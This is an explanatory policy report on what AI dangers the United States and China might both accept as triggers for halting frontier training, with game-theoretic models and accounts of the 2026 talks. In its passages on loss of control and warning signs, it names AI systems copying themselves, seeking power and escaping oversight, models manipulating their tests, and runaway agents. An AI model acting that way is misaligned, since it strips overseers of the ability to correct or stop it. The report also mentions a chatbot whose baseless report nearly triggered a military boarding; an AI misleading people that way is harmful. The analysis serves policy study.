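# AI risks feared by both the United States and China as triggers for halting AI training

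## What a conditional halt on AI training is, and why its trigger matters

A conditional halt on AI training is an agreement between states to stop training their most capable AI systems if and only if a condition they set in advance, called the halt trigger, is met. The trigger can be a test result, such as a model doing well at a dangerous task, or an incident in the outside world. The United States and China matter most because their companies train the leading models. Any agreement between them would have to settle which dangers both governments fear enough, and benefit from little enough, to accept as triggers.

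Training a model means adjusting its internal numbers, called parameters, until its output improves, which takes a vast number of arithmetic operations on text, images and other data. Frontier training means training the most capable general-purpose models of the day, and that frontier moves every few months. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim et al., 2025) lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as the three established frontier companies in the United States. China's industry is more spread out. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) includes DeepSeek and Z.ai among China's frontier laboratories, and describes the shock in Silicon Valley at how close Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, had come to the American models.

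The Chinese models that caused the shock are open-weight, meaning anyone can download, run and modify their trained parameters. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, July 2026) took the American lead over China to be about seven months.

### Moratoriums, pacing and use rules

Some proposals would stop training at once. In *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil drafted a global moratorium on dangerous AI development. Such drafts usually limit computation, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), or single steps of arithmetic. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) limits training to 10²⁴ FLOP. DeepSeek used about three times that much to train DeepSeek-V3, a model near the state of the art in August 2025. A government that joined would therefore have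 to end frontier training on the day the agreement took effect, regardless of the results of its tests of the models.

A conditional agreement uses computing power only to select which models to examine closely. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a treaty of this type. Developers that exceed a set amount of training compute would have to submit to audits of their models, security and management, and an international network of government AI safety institutes could pause development if it judged the risk unacceptable. The treaty is politically attractive because a government can sign it without conceding that AI is already too dangerous to continue. It only has to say what would convince it. But this also makes the treaty easy to sign for a government that thinks the trigger is remote, and that government may reconsider when a model gets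 close.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026), the head of Anthropic, proposes slowing improvements in AI capabilities, rather than halting them, so that work on the risks can keep up. He adds that progress "will still seem fast".

A use rule restricts what people may do with AI without restricting training. The newest example is an understanding between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, which US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described on November 20, 2026. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), both leaders accept that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. Both militaries could follow that rule for decades while laboratories in their countries kept training stronger models.

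### One imaginary agreement, step by step

Suppose that Washington and Beijing sign a conditional halt, and that the danger they choose is AI help with biological weapons.

They start by naming the capability, and they have to name it narrowly. A model that answers examination questions about viruses may be of no practical use to somebody who has never worked in a laboratory. So the text might describe a trial: people without training in biology attempt an agreed set of laboratory tasks, half of them with the model and half with only ordinary tools such as a search engine. The gap between the groups measures the model's uplift, the added ability to do harm that a person gets from it. The trigger could be, say, a doubling of the success rate. (That figure is only an illustration.)

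The science behind the tests is weak. Scholefield and colleagues point out that small changes in a question's wording can shift a model's score a good deal. Nobody can list in advance every way a model might cause harm, and the UK's AI Security Institute, which tests models, does not believe its own evaluations can certify a system as safe. There is also a dispute about what a result means. Luca Righetti, a researcher cited by Scholefield and colleagues, argues that a model that does badly on a test of dangerous skills is probably safe in that respect, while one that does well may or may not be dangerous. Righetti would therefore first decide what result would persuade a policymaker to stop, then design a test that could produce it, such as a randomised trial with non-experts. Miotti and Wasil would instead require developers to produce positive evidence of safety.

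After an ambiguous result, training can continue if the halt trigger requires proof of danger, but must stop if it requires proof of safety. A government worried about losing its lead will presumably insist on requiring proof of danger.

When a laboratory's new model crosses the threshold, someone has to tell the other side, and by then the model already exists. A halt on training doesn't remove it, so the agreement would need separate rules for storing, releasing or deleting it. This is one reason to set the trigger early. In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026) argues that the two governments should negotiate "when to brake" using warning signs that appear before the dangerous capability does. These signs include a rapid rise in the share of AI research that AI does by itself, more sophisticated attempts by models to manipulate their tests, and unusual jumps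 in the use of computing power. However, an early trigger can cause false alarms. A jump in computing power may come from a model that is large but not dangerous, and a government that has stopped its whole industry over a false alarm would probably be reluctant to do so again.

Once the trigger is met, both sides stop, including a side whose own models have not crossed the threshold. It is simplest to halt training runs above a fixed amount of compute, because chips are physical objects from a concentrated supply chain and inspectors can count them. The halt would then begin when a model reaches a certain capability, but cover training runs according to the compute they use. This is an imperfect fit because, as Finke notes, models would keep improving under a compute limit through better data and algorithms. Either side might also cheat, and Wagman, who once chaired the risk group of the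 Financial Action Task Force, the international body against money laundering, does not think perfect verification is possible. The more modest aim is to make detection likely enough, and the consequences serious enough, that complying is the better choice.

The last step is resuming training, and drafters have given it the least thought. Finke reviewed arms control and environmental treaties from the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 to the Paris Agreement and found none with criteria for ending the whole treaty once it had served its purpose. Their exit terms mostly cover states that want to leave early. Finke judges possible conditions for relaxing a limit on AI by four standards: whether they track the real risk, whether everyone can verify that they have been met, how much freedom they leave each state, and whether earlier treaties have used something similar. These standards conflict.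 A fixed expiry date is easy to verify and has plenty of precedent, but it does not depend on whether AI has become safer. Approval by a council of experts tracks the risk better, but it binds each government to a judgement it may not share.

Finke recommends a five-year limit on training compute, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for relaxing it. If the parties could not agree on those conditions, they could extend the limit by two years or let it end. Any state could withdraw on four months' notice after extraordinary events. The notice period roughly matches the shortest time anyone has taken to build a frontier data centre so far, so that signatories could respond if an outsider started building one.

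In the imaginary agreement, the natural condition would be that safeguards now keep dangerous help from people who ask for it. This is hard to establish. Finke describes a trial in which paid testers spent about 3,000 hours trying to get forbidden answers out of a protected model. None succeeded on all ten test questions, but when the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people did within five days.

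### A fear for one side, a prize for the other

If the agreement's trigger were instead skill at breaking into defended computer networks, and an American model crossed the threshold first, both countries would have to stop training. The United States could still use its model, while China would have promised not to train one like it. It is hard to picture a Chinese government signing that without getting a great deal in return, and an American government unsure of its lead would fear that China might get there first. Under the biological trigger, the first laboratory to cross the threshold seems to gain much less, because the people who benefit most from the new skill are amateurs whom neither government controls.

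The trigger determines when a halt begins and therefore where each state stands in AI at that point, which states will consider before they sign. Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will refuse any deal on the pace of AI that leaves it permanently in second place, and that Washington must be ready to use threats to bring about a mutual deal. The objection applies more strongly to a halt than to a slowdown, because a halt freezes the ranking. In September 2026, Trump agreed to a new alert system for AI incidents but was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A trigger that seemed to give up that lead would meet the same reluctance.

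Wagman thinks the two governments will not agree on surveillance, censorship or military use, but could agree on catastrophes from which neither benefits. Wagman lists systems that copy themselves and escape oversight, systems that speed up the development of their own successors, and catastrophic biological or cyber harm. Most of these are plausible, but cyber harm is doubtful, at least as a reason to stop training. In the interview where he described the military understanding, Bessent called the lead of American laboratories the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers already use, AsiaOne reported. A government that sees stronger models of its own as the answer to its rival's cyberattacks has a reason to keep training them.

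Three dangers look like serious candidates for a shared trigger. The first is AI helping terrorists who want weapons capable of mass casualties. Xiao considers misuse by non-state actors (terrorist groups, criminal groups or individuals acting without a government's authority) the clearest opening for early cooperation. The second is loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, correct or shut down an AI system. This would endanger the country that built the system along with everyone else. The third is AI in nuclear launch decisions. It has the best diplomatic record of the three because of a 2024 statement by the two presidents, although they agreed only to a rule on how AI is used.

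The other three capabilities would make poor triggers because each country would fear them in its rival but find them useful itself. Offensive cyber capability threatens each country's power grids and banks, but it also helps each country's intelligence services break into the other's systems. A government would be alarmed by AI that can shift political opinion on a large scale if its own citizens were the target, but tempted to use it abroad. Battlefield autonomy, meaning weapons that find and attack targets without a person's decision, could win battles for the army that has it first.

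### Official talks and Track II

Evidence about what the two countries fear comes partly from official and unofficial talks between them. In official talks, government representatives meet and can commit their states. A Track II dialogue is an unofficial meeting of experts from the two countries, who often have links to their governments. They can speak more freely but cannot make commitments for their governments. Siddiqui and colleagues give the example of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between scientists. According to Xiao, the governments held an official dialogue on AI in May 2024 and then none for more than two years, which left unofficial talks as nearly the only channel during that time.

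Agreement among scientists is therefore weaker evidence than it may seem. Xiao observes that companies and universities have much of the knowledge about frontier AI, while government has the authority to act on it. Xiao says that the experts have already gone through many of the technical questions and that the main obstacles are political. Some experts also worry that attending such a meeting will make their next visa or academic exchange harder to get.

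The United States and China have reopened official talks on AI, which the White House calls the Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue and China's State Council calls the AI Dialogue (ChinaTechNews.com, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). The Trump administration has used "super intelligence" to mean AI in general since September, but elsewhere the term means AI far beyond human ability. After Xi's visit to Washington, Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) announced the dialogue and an agreement to set up a communication channel for AI incidents. As of early December 2026, the two governments have both of these but no agreement to halt training on any condition. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

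## When does a shared fear make a halt acceptable to both sides?

Two governments can fear the same danger and still refuse to halt training over it. Siddiqui and colleagues compared 44 policy and company documents from the United States and China and found at least moderate overlap on every major category of AI risk except privacy. But a government can name a risk in a document without making the large sacrifices that a halt could require.

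The mutual-fear test is stricter. A capability passes if each state expects more harm than gain from it, even if that state alone had it. The last condition matters most because almost any government would like its rival to go without a powerful weapon, but few would give up the chance to be its only owner. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) points out that this preference can deter a state even from joint safety research, because safety work sometimes makes everyone's models more capable.

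In one Cold War case, a shared fear seems to have made cooperation acceptable to both sides. In the early 1960s, the United States shared with the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonations. Neither government stood to gain from an unauthorised detonation, whichever side owned the warhead. However, sharing the designs demanded little of either side, since neither had to give up a weapon.

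The two governments do not have to fear a capability equally for a halt to be acceptable to both. Each only has to expect more harm from the capability than it would gain from having it alone. If one expects a harm of 20 and the other a harm of 3, and each would gain only 1, a halt is acceptable to both. It is not acceptable to a government that expects a harm of 20 but a gain of 30.

A government may also fear a capability only in its rival's hands, which gives it a reason to restrict the rival or to develop the capability first. It has a reason to stop its own training only if it fears the capability no matter who has it. AI help for terrorists is appealing as a trigger partly because the danger seems to depend little on whose model they use.

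Finally, both governments may fear the same catastrophe but disagree about whether a particular test result makes it more likely. A trigger needs them to agree about the measurable capability as well as the disaster. Suppose both put the damage at 800. One thinks a model that passes the test has a 1 in 100 chance of causing the catastrophe, so it expects a harm of 8. The other thinks the chance is 1 in 1,000 and expects a harm of 0.8. If having the capability alone is worth 1 to each of them, the first government would give it up and the second would not.

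### A game between two states

A simple game makes the conditions exact. The numbers are invented, and they illustrate the argument rather than estimate anything. Suppose that a model has crossed the agreed threshold, and that the United States and China each choose once, at the same time, whether to halt or continue. Each state that continues causes harm *h* to both. A state that continues alone also receives the sole-possession gain, *s*. A state that halts alone suffers an extra loss, *r*, because only its rival goes on. One state's payoffs are then:

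| | The rival halts | The rival continues |
|---|---|---|
| **The state halts** | 0 | −r − h |
| **The state continues** | s − h | −2h |

If the rival halts, a state does better to halt when *h* is greater than *s*. If this holds for both states, the mutual-fear test is met. If the rival continues, the state does better to halt only when *h* is greater than *r*, because it must accept the rival's lead to avoid adding to the danger.

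| h, s, r | Both halt | Continue alone | Halt alone | Both continue | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 1, 1 | 0 | −7 | −9 | −16 | Halt, whatever the rival does |
| 8, 5, 10 | 0 | −3 | −18 | −16 | Halt only if the rival halts |
| 2, 6, 6 | 0 | 4 | −8 | −4 | Continue, whatever the rival does |
| 8, 9, 9 | 0 | 1 | −17 | −16 | Continue, whatever the rival does |

With 8, 1, 1 the two governments hardly need a treaty, since each would stop on its own. With 2, 6, 6 they are in a prisoner's dilemma, where each does better by continuing whatever the other does, but both end up with −4 when they would have had 0 if both stopped. In the last row the harm is as large as in the first, but *s* and *r* are 9, so the governments are again in a prisoner's dilemma. Persuading them that a capability is very dangerous therefore does not help if they also conclude from the same evidence that it would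 win a war.

The 8, 5, 10 case is a stag hunt, a story from Rousseau that Jervis used in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) to explain why states arm. If all the hunters stay at their posts, they catch a stag and eat well. If one leaves to chase a rabbit, the others get nothing, so each stays only if he trusts the rest to stay. In this case, a state gains 3 by halting if its rival halts, and loses 2 by halting if its rival continues. Halting has the higher expected payoff once the state thinks its rival is more than 40 per cent likely to halt. If *r* were 20 instead of 10, the threshold would be 80 per cent.

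The two states can also be in a game of Chicken. With a harm of 8, a sole-possession gain of 9 and an *r* of only 1, each state wants to continue if the other halts, but would rather halt than have both continue. Each side therefore tries to make the other stop first. Jervis lists some of the usual tactics, including making commitments that are hard to back out of and pretending not to understand.

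Jervis was writing more broadly about the security dilemma, in which many of the steps a state takes to protect itself make other states less safe. Britain needed a navy that could keep its shipping lanes open, but any such navy threatened every country with a coast or colonies. A government that encourages frontier training because it fears falling behind will frighten its rival in much the same way.

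Jervis thought that the fear of being exploited, which is *r* in the game, drives the dilemma more than anything else. Before the United States built the hydrogen bomb, Americans disagreed about how bad being exploited would be. Opponents of a crash programme believed that the country could survive a Soviet lead, while supporters thought catastrophe "all but certain" if the Soviets got the bomb first. Officials can also overlook mutual restraint. A British army memorandum of 1903, on railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan, compared what would happen if Britain built one, if Russia did, and if both did. As Jervis notes, it left out the possibility that neither would.

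### Does holding back reduce the danger?

With the values 8, 1 and 1, halting was best even if the rival continued, because each extra state in the race was assumed to add to the harm. That assumption may not hold. A second country with dangerous models may add another chance of an accident or theft, but it adds no harm if the first such model does all the damage.

Suppose instead that each state suffers a harm of 8 whether one or both of them continue. If its rival continues, a state now gets −9 by halting and −8 by continuing, so it continues too. It would still halt if its rival did, so the easiest case has become a stag hunt.

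Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, model two countries racing towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace human thinking in most economic and military tasks. The winner receives *A*, the loser receives *B*, and both suffer a single shared harm *c* if either accelerates. A country that keeps to the slower pace while its rival accelerates wins with probability *x*, which is less than one half. Accelerating alone is therefore worth an extra (0.5 − x)(A − B), before subtracting the harm. If *A* is 100, *B* is 20 and *x* is 0.3, the extra is 16. If the harm is below 16, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If it is above 16, mutual caution and mutual acceleration are both stable, and the problem is to settle on caution. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) describes the race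 to superintelligence in similar terms and calls it a trust dilemma.

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, is more pessimistic. Tan models a race already under way, in which each side expects the other to deploy AGI if it waits. Both sides then face the same catastrophe whether they wait or not, so it doesn't affect their decision, however large it is. Each side deploys too early because it expects to be left with almost nothing if it loses the race. Tan argues that a smaller disaster along the way would not stop them, because winning would still be as attractive. This counts against using an incident as the trigger for a halt. But Tan assumes that the winner takes nearly everything, and the argument weakens as the capability becomes less valuable to its owner. A believable agreement would also change what each side expects of the other.

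Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, fall somewhere in between. In their model the risk depends on how careful the winner was, so a cautious state makes the world safer if it still wins. They assume that racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe and that pausing carries none. By their formulas, if two evenly matched states are in a winner-takes-all race with little uncertainty about the technology, pausing is the best reply to a pause once the catastrophe is about 1.6 times as bad as victory is good. Pausing while the rival races is the best reply only once the catastrophe is almost 9 times as bad. A treaty would be most useful between those figures, where each government is frightened enough to stop with the other but not to stop alone. The 15 per cent comes from surveys of AI researchers, and a government may not accept it. If racing carried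 a 1 per cent risk, the threshold for answering a pause with a pause would rise from 1.6 to about 3.8.

### What else the training would have produced

So far the payoffs in the game have included only the dangerous capability. But frontier training produces general-purpose models, and the run that makes a model more useful to a terrorist may also make it better at medicine, programming and science. Let *g* be the value of everything else that the halted training would have produced. A state that continues receives *g* whatever its rival does. Halting is then the best reply to a halt only if *h* is greater than *s* + *g*.

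This is the main objection to the claim that states give up little by halting over a trigger with little military payoff. In the 8, 1, 1 case, any *g* above 7 creates a prisoner's dilemma. If *g* is 10, a state gets 3 by continuing alone, −9 by halting alone and −6 if both continue. Both would still prefer a joint halt to both continuing, so an agreement they could enforce would be worth having. Once *g* passes 16, neither would want a joint halt, because the benefits of training would exceed the harm from both continuing. A capability can therefore easily pass the mutual-fear test while both governments still consider it a poor reason to stop training.

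Nobody knows how large *g* is. Abraham and colleagues cite estimates that AI could be worth as much as $17.1 trillion to $25.6 trillion a year worldwide. *g* is smaller, because people could keep using existing models during a halt and would lose only what new training would have added, but it is probably still very large.

Jervis treats pressing domestic needs as a reason for restraint, because money spent on arms is not available for anything else. AI differs from the weapons in that older theory because a government that halts AI training may be giving up something it wants for those same needs.

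Timing affects the comparison too. In a longer version of Abraham and colleagues' model, the countries choose again in each round and earn ordinary income from AI until AGI arrives. Suppose a country earns 1 more per round by accelerating. If AGI has a one in ten chance of arriving in each round, the country will hold back only if the shared cost exceeds the advantage of accelerating alone by more than 9. If the chance is one in two, an excess of more than 1 is enough. Governments should therefore find it easier to accept a halt that starts when the danger is close than a moratorium today. This supports a conditional halt, but it also counts against Wagman's recommendation to set the trigger early.

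One reply to the objection is to make the halt short. If *g* builds up at 12 a year, it reaches 3 in a three-month halt, and a harm of 8 is still greater than 1 + 3. At the same rate, *g* would reach 60 under the five-year limit that Finke recommends. But a short halt is only worthwhile if developers use the time to remove the danger, for example by building safeguards. Otherwise the two countries lose 3 and suffer the harm three months later. With a short halt, each side can also check whether the other has kept its word, and loses little if it hasn't, an advantage Jervis saw in small bargains generally.

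The other reply is to make the halt narrow, so that the two governments forbid training on, say, certain virology data and let everything else continue. That would cut *g* sharply if developers can separate the dangerous skill from the useful ones, but there is reason to doubt that they can do so cleanly. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control, because its civilian and military uses are nearly indistinguishable and it is widespread in both sectors. A narrow halt is also harder to check. Inspectors can count chips without seeing the training data, but they would have to examine that data to confirm that a training run leaves out the forbidden material.

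### Cheating and inspection

The game assumes that each state does what it has chosen to do, but in practice a state might announce a halt and secretly continue. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) finds that the fear of such cheating, which many people think explains why arms control is uncommon, is only part of the explanation, because a state can prove its compliance by letting inspectors in. In the paper's model, two states would always reach a deal if inspection had no side effects, however tempting it was to cheat.

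A state under inspection has to be open enough for its rival to catch it cheating, but not so open that the rival learns how to defeat it. Sometimes no level of openness meets both conditions. Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing the most intrusive inspections. According to Coe and Vaynman, it did so because it expected the United States to use the information to overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, the great powers agreed to limit the building of large warships, which each could monitor through espionage, but they reached no such agreement on armies or air forces.

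Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on making the material for nuclear bombs with a ban on turning that material into bombs. To enforce the first, inspectors need access to reactors and enrichment plants, which are large, few and slow. To enforce the second, they might have to search many military bases, because the work is small, quick and easy to disguise as ordinary explosives testing. A halt on all large training runs is more like the ban on making the material, and a halt on one skill is more like the ban on building the bomb. If this analogy holds, narrowing a halt to reduce *g* makes it harder to verify.

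The value of *g* also undermines the more hopeful part of their theory. In their model, arms cost money, so a deal creates savings that the two sides can divide. But frontier training may earn more than it costs, in which case a deal to stop it could leave both sides poorer, even with perfect inspection.

### Mistaken beliefs, companies and other countries

The game assumes that each government knows the other's payoffs, but real governments have to guess and may guess badly. Karl Mueller, also writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argues that stability depends on what leaders believe AGI can do, whether or not they are right. A government that would gladly halt may continue because it wrongly thinks its rival expects a large military gain. Jervis gives an example of how such mistakes persist. When US Secretary of State Dean Acheson defended the NATO treaty in 1949, he said it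 was aimed only at aggressors, and that anyone who objected should remember the proverb about the guilty fleeing when nobody pursues them. By that reasoning, Soviet fear of the treaty was evidence of Soviet guilt. An American government that regards its lead in AI as purely defensive could easily misread Chinese objections in the same way.

Sharing information can make a race more dangerous. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams that can give up safety to gain speed. Suppose there are two teams, each regards the other's success as no better than a disaster, and skill and risk-taking matter about equally. By the paper's formulas, the chance of disaster is 50 per cent if neither team knows how capable either one is, and 67 per cent if both know, because a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts safety to stay ahead. Under a conditional halt, the two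 countries would have to share test results, and each would learn how close the race was.

Companies do most of the training, and a company may want to continue when its government would rather stop, because it earns much of *g* for itself and bears only a small part of *h*. Abraham and colleagues assume instead that countries guide their firms' choices. Vaynman and Volpe would make leading companies parties to any agreement, in what they call an AI cartel, and expect some to join for access to markets and state resources. But their cartel would keep military AI distinguishable from civilian AI rather than halt training, and firms have less reason to join an agreement that stops their main business.

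Other countries also make a halt harder. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, when no team knows its own or any other team's capability, the chance of disaster is 80 per cent with five teams and 50 per cent with two. The effect of a third country that keeps training while the United States and China consider a halt depends on how the harm occurs. If each country's training adds to the harm, the third country makes every outcome worse by the same amount, which does not change either government's best choice. If the first dangerous model causes all the harm, the harm occurs even when both governments halt, so each does better by continuing.

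## What the two governments' own documents say they fear

In the two-state game, each state decides whether to halt based on the harm it expects and the advantage it hopes for. Governments publish much more about the harm than about the advantage, so official documents can provide evidence for only half of the mutual-fear test. These documents also differ greatly in legal force.

The most detailed Chinese list of AI risks is in the *AI Safety Governance Framework*, from TC260, the committee that writes China's national cybersecurity standards. TC260 published the first version in September 2024, the second in September 2025 and the third in 2026. Companies are not legally required to follow it. China's *Global AI Governance Action Plan* of July 2025 is a non-binding diplomatic proposal. The binding rules include the *Interim Measures* of 2023, which regulators enforce against companies that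 offer generative AI to the Chinese public. Since January 2026, the Cybersecurity Law has also included an article that commits the state to monitoring and assessing AI risks, without specifying any.

President Biden's national security memorandum of October 2024 gave orders to federal agencies, and a companion framework set out what they may not do with AI. Congress put a policy on AI and nuclear weapons into the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025. Trump revoked Biden's main order on AI in January 2025 and told officials to review the policies that followed from it. The memorandum is therefore better evidence of what American security agencies feared in 2024 than of policy today. *America's AI Action Plan*, which Trump's White House published in July 2025, recommends actions to federal agencies and imposes no duties on AI companies. The American record of the September 2026 summit,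 a White House fact sheet titled *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), has no legal force either.

| Danger | Chinese texts | Legal force | American texts | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | TC260 framework: AI lets non-experts design, make and use them | Guidance | 2024 memorandum: test whether models speed up their development. Action Plan: same danger, plus screening of DNA orders | Order to agencies; recommendations |
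| Loss of control | TC260 framework: AI could copy itself and try to seize control. Xi's speech of July 2026 | Guidance; speech | 2024 memorandum: test whether models can act maliciously by themselves. Action Plan: research on controlling AI | Order to agencies; recommendations |
| Nuclear command | Xi and Biden's 2024 statement: people decide on nuclear use | Political commitment | The same statement. Companion framework and defence act: keep people in the decision | Political commitment; order to agencies; statute |
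| Cyberattack | TC260 framework: AI finds and exploits software flaws automatically | Guidance | 2024 memorandum: test models' offensive skill. Action Plan: same danger | Order to agencies; recommendations |
| Persuasion | TC260 framework: "cognitive warfare" and foreign interference | Guidance | Action Plan: foreign influence through Chinese models | Recommendations |
| Social stability | *Interim Measures*: no content that undermines stability | Binding on companies | No close counterpart. Action Plan: drop misinformation from federal risk guidance | Recommendations |

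### Weapons and cyberattack

The two governments' stated fears are most similar on biological and chemical weapons. In a 2024 document, TC260 warned that AI could greatly reduce the skill a non-expert needs to design, synthesise, acquire and use nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. The 2025 version describes how this might happen. Models learn from very broad material, including some weapons-related science, and search tools add more. Extremists could then acquire knowledge that existing controls were supposed to keep from them.

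Biden's memorandum responded to a similar worry by directing the AI Safety Institute, then the Commerce Department's testing body, to seek voluntary tests of at least two frontier models within 180 days. The tests were to cover offensive cyber operations, biological and chemical weapons, malicious behaviour without human direction, and the automated development of other models that could do these things.

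The Action Plan also recognizes the biological danger but proposes a different safeguard. It would require institutions with federal research funding to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders and check customers. That may be a sensible policy, and it would cost far less than a halt, but a government that expects screening to stop terrorists has less reason to stop AI training.

TC260's 2024 framework lists AI-designed cyber weapons in the same entry as biological ones, as a misuse of dual-use technology (technology with both civilian and military uses). The shared entry does not show that China would accept a halt over either. A government can fear these weapons and still want the military advantages of AI. Biden's memorandum, for example, also told the agencies to use frontier AI for national security. TC260's framework lists no military advantages, but TC260 writes civilian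 standards and does not speak for the Chinese military, so the omission is not evidence that the military sees none.

### Loss of control

Chinese leaders have raised this danger in prominent speeches. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, Xi said countries must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". The quotation appears in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) by MIRI, an American research group. MIRI chose its quotations to show that China is willing to coordinate, and its staff drafted the 2025 treaty that would limit training to 10²⁴ FLOP.

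Some of these fears concern competition between countries more than AI itself. At Davos in January 2025, Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang warned that "reckless competition among countries" would bring a "gray rhino", an obvious danger that people ignore. In July 2025, Premier Li Qiang called for a global framework with broad consensus as soon as possible. Among the officials in MIRI's collection, Zhang Jun, then China's ambassador to the United Nations, came closest to proposing a halt. He told the Security Council in 2023 that mankind must be able "to press the stop button at critical moments", but did not say who should press it or what should trigger it.

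TC260's 2024 framework is more specific. It describes a future AI that acquires outside resources, copies itself, becomes self-aware, seeks power and tries to take control from humans. The 2025 version makes preventing loss of control one of its governing principles. Of these behaviours, self-copying could serve as a trigger for halting training, because a laboratory can give a model the chance to copy itself and record whether it does. There is no agreed test for self-awareness, so it could hardly serve as a trigger.

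Trump's Action Plan has no heading for loss of control. The nearest passage says that developers do not fully understand how their models work, and recommends research under DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, on interpreting and controlling them. The stated worry is that unpredictable systems are hard to use in defence and other work where lives are at stake. Treasury Secretary Bessent went further after meeting Chinese officials in September 2026. According to Sing Tao Daily's *中美將於深圳重啟AI安全對話 商討風險管控與應急機制* (2026), he said the two sides wanted a formal channel to agree on major AI risks such as runaway agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves and escape control.

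### Persuasion and social stability

Each government describes AI persuasion as a danger the other might pose. TC260 warns of "cognitive warfare", the use of AI to spread fabricated news and interfere in other countries' internal affairs. The Action Plan calls for federal evaluators to check Chinese models for agreement with Communist Party positions. Neither text suggests that becoming more persuasive would harm its own government.

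China's rules are most forceful on social stability. The *Interim Measures* forbid AI services to generate content that incites subversion of state power or undermines national unity and social stability. A service that could sway public opinion or mobilise the public must also pass a security assessment. By contrast, the Action Plan would remove references to misinformation from the federal government's guidance on managing AI risk. Much of what Beijing regulates as a hazard would be protected speech in the eyes of this White House, so social stability is very unlikely to be a shared trigger.

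### The official contacts of 2026

The two governments began discussing these dangers directly again in 2026. At a summit in Beijing in May, they agreed to a new round of talks on AI safety, as Chow reported in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (2026). The first exchange took place in New York on September 20. Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the Chinese side, and Bessent and US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer represented the United States. Xinhua's readout, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), was about trade and included one sentence on AI.

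Four days later, a spokesperson for China's commerce ministry called it the two countries' first AI dialogue under their economic and trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The Biden administration had already held AI talks with China in 2024, outside that mechanism. Officials who handle both AI and tariffs can offer concessions on one in exchange for progress on the other, but a tariff dispute could also interrupt the AI talks.

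A near-miss may have given the meeting some urgency. According to Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a Chinese commentary on the talks, CNN reported on September 18 that an AI chatbot had misled American military analysts that spring with a report that a Chinese cargo ship was carrying nuclear components to Iran. Aircraft were already in the air for a boarding operation when a senior analyst reread the report and found it baseless. The Pentagon declined to comment, and China's foreign ministry said it was unaware of the incident. Huxiu connects the episode to the talks only by their dates and acknowledges that neither government has made the connection. The timing is weak evidence, since the two countries had already agreed in May to talk. The episode does show that an AI incident need not involve a dangerous capability, since this one happened because people believed a chatbot's mistake.

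Xi's state visit to Washington ended on September 25 with an agreement on a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* quotes the two governments' descriptions of the agreement side by side, and they are nearly the same. They differ on the date of the next exchange, which is "by November 2026" in the White House's version and "in November 2026" in the version from China's State Council. They also use different names for the technology. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House announced both sides had agreed to use Trump's term, "super intelligence", but the Chinese text does not use it. The difference in names probably matters little, but it shows that even a short joint text can let each government describe the agreement in its own way.

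### What counts as an incident

The fact sheet does not define an incident, as Stan noted in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026). American officials had proposed alerts for AI incidents that amount to national security threats. Huxiu reported that the two sides had not settled who decides what a serious threat is, or whether one side may set the threshold alone. In late September, it described the channel as still a concept. China insisted on reciprocity.

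The definition of a reportable incident would determine how much the two governments sent through the channel. Huxiu cites Stanford University's AI Index, which recorded 362 AI safety incidents in 2025, or about one a day. It also cites CLTR, a British research organisation, which recorded 306 cases of AI out of control in July 2026 alone, or about ten a day. If each government passed on everything of that sort, the other would soon stop reading. If each reported only what it considered a threat to national security, the channel might go unused for years, and either side could keep an embarrassing failure to itself.

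Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, previewed the November agenda in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*. A person involved in the Chinese negotiations told the account that time had been very short in September, so the two countries planned to discuss specific problems in November. They would first discuss how to classify and grade risks, including which model behaviours count as serious loss of control. They would then settle which incidents to report, how quickly, with what information, and what should happen if a government fails to report one.

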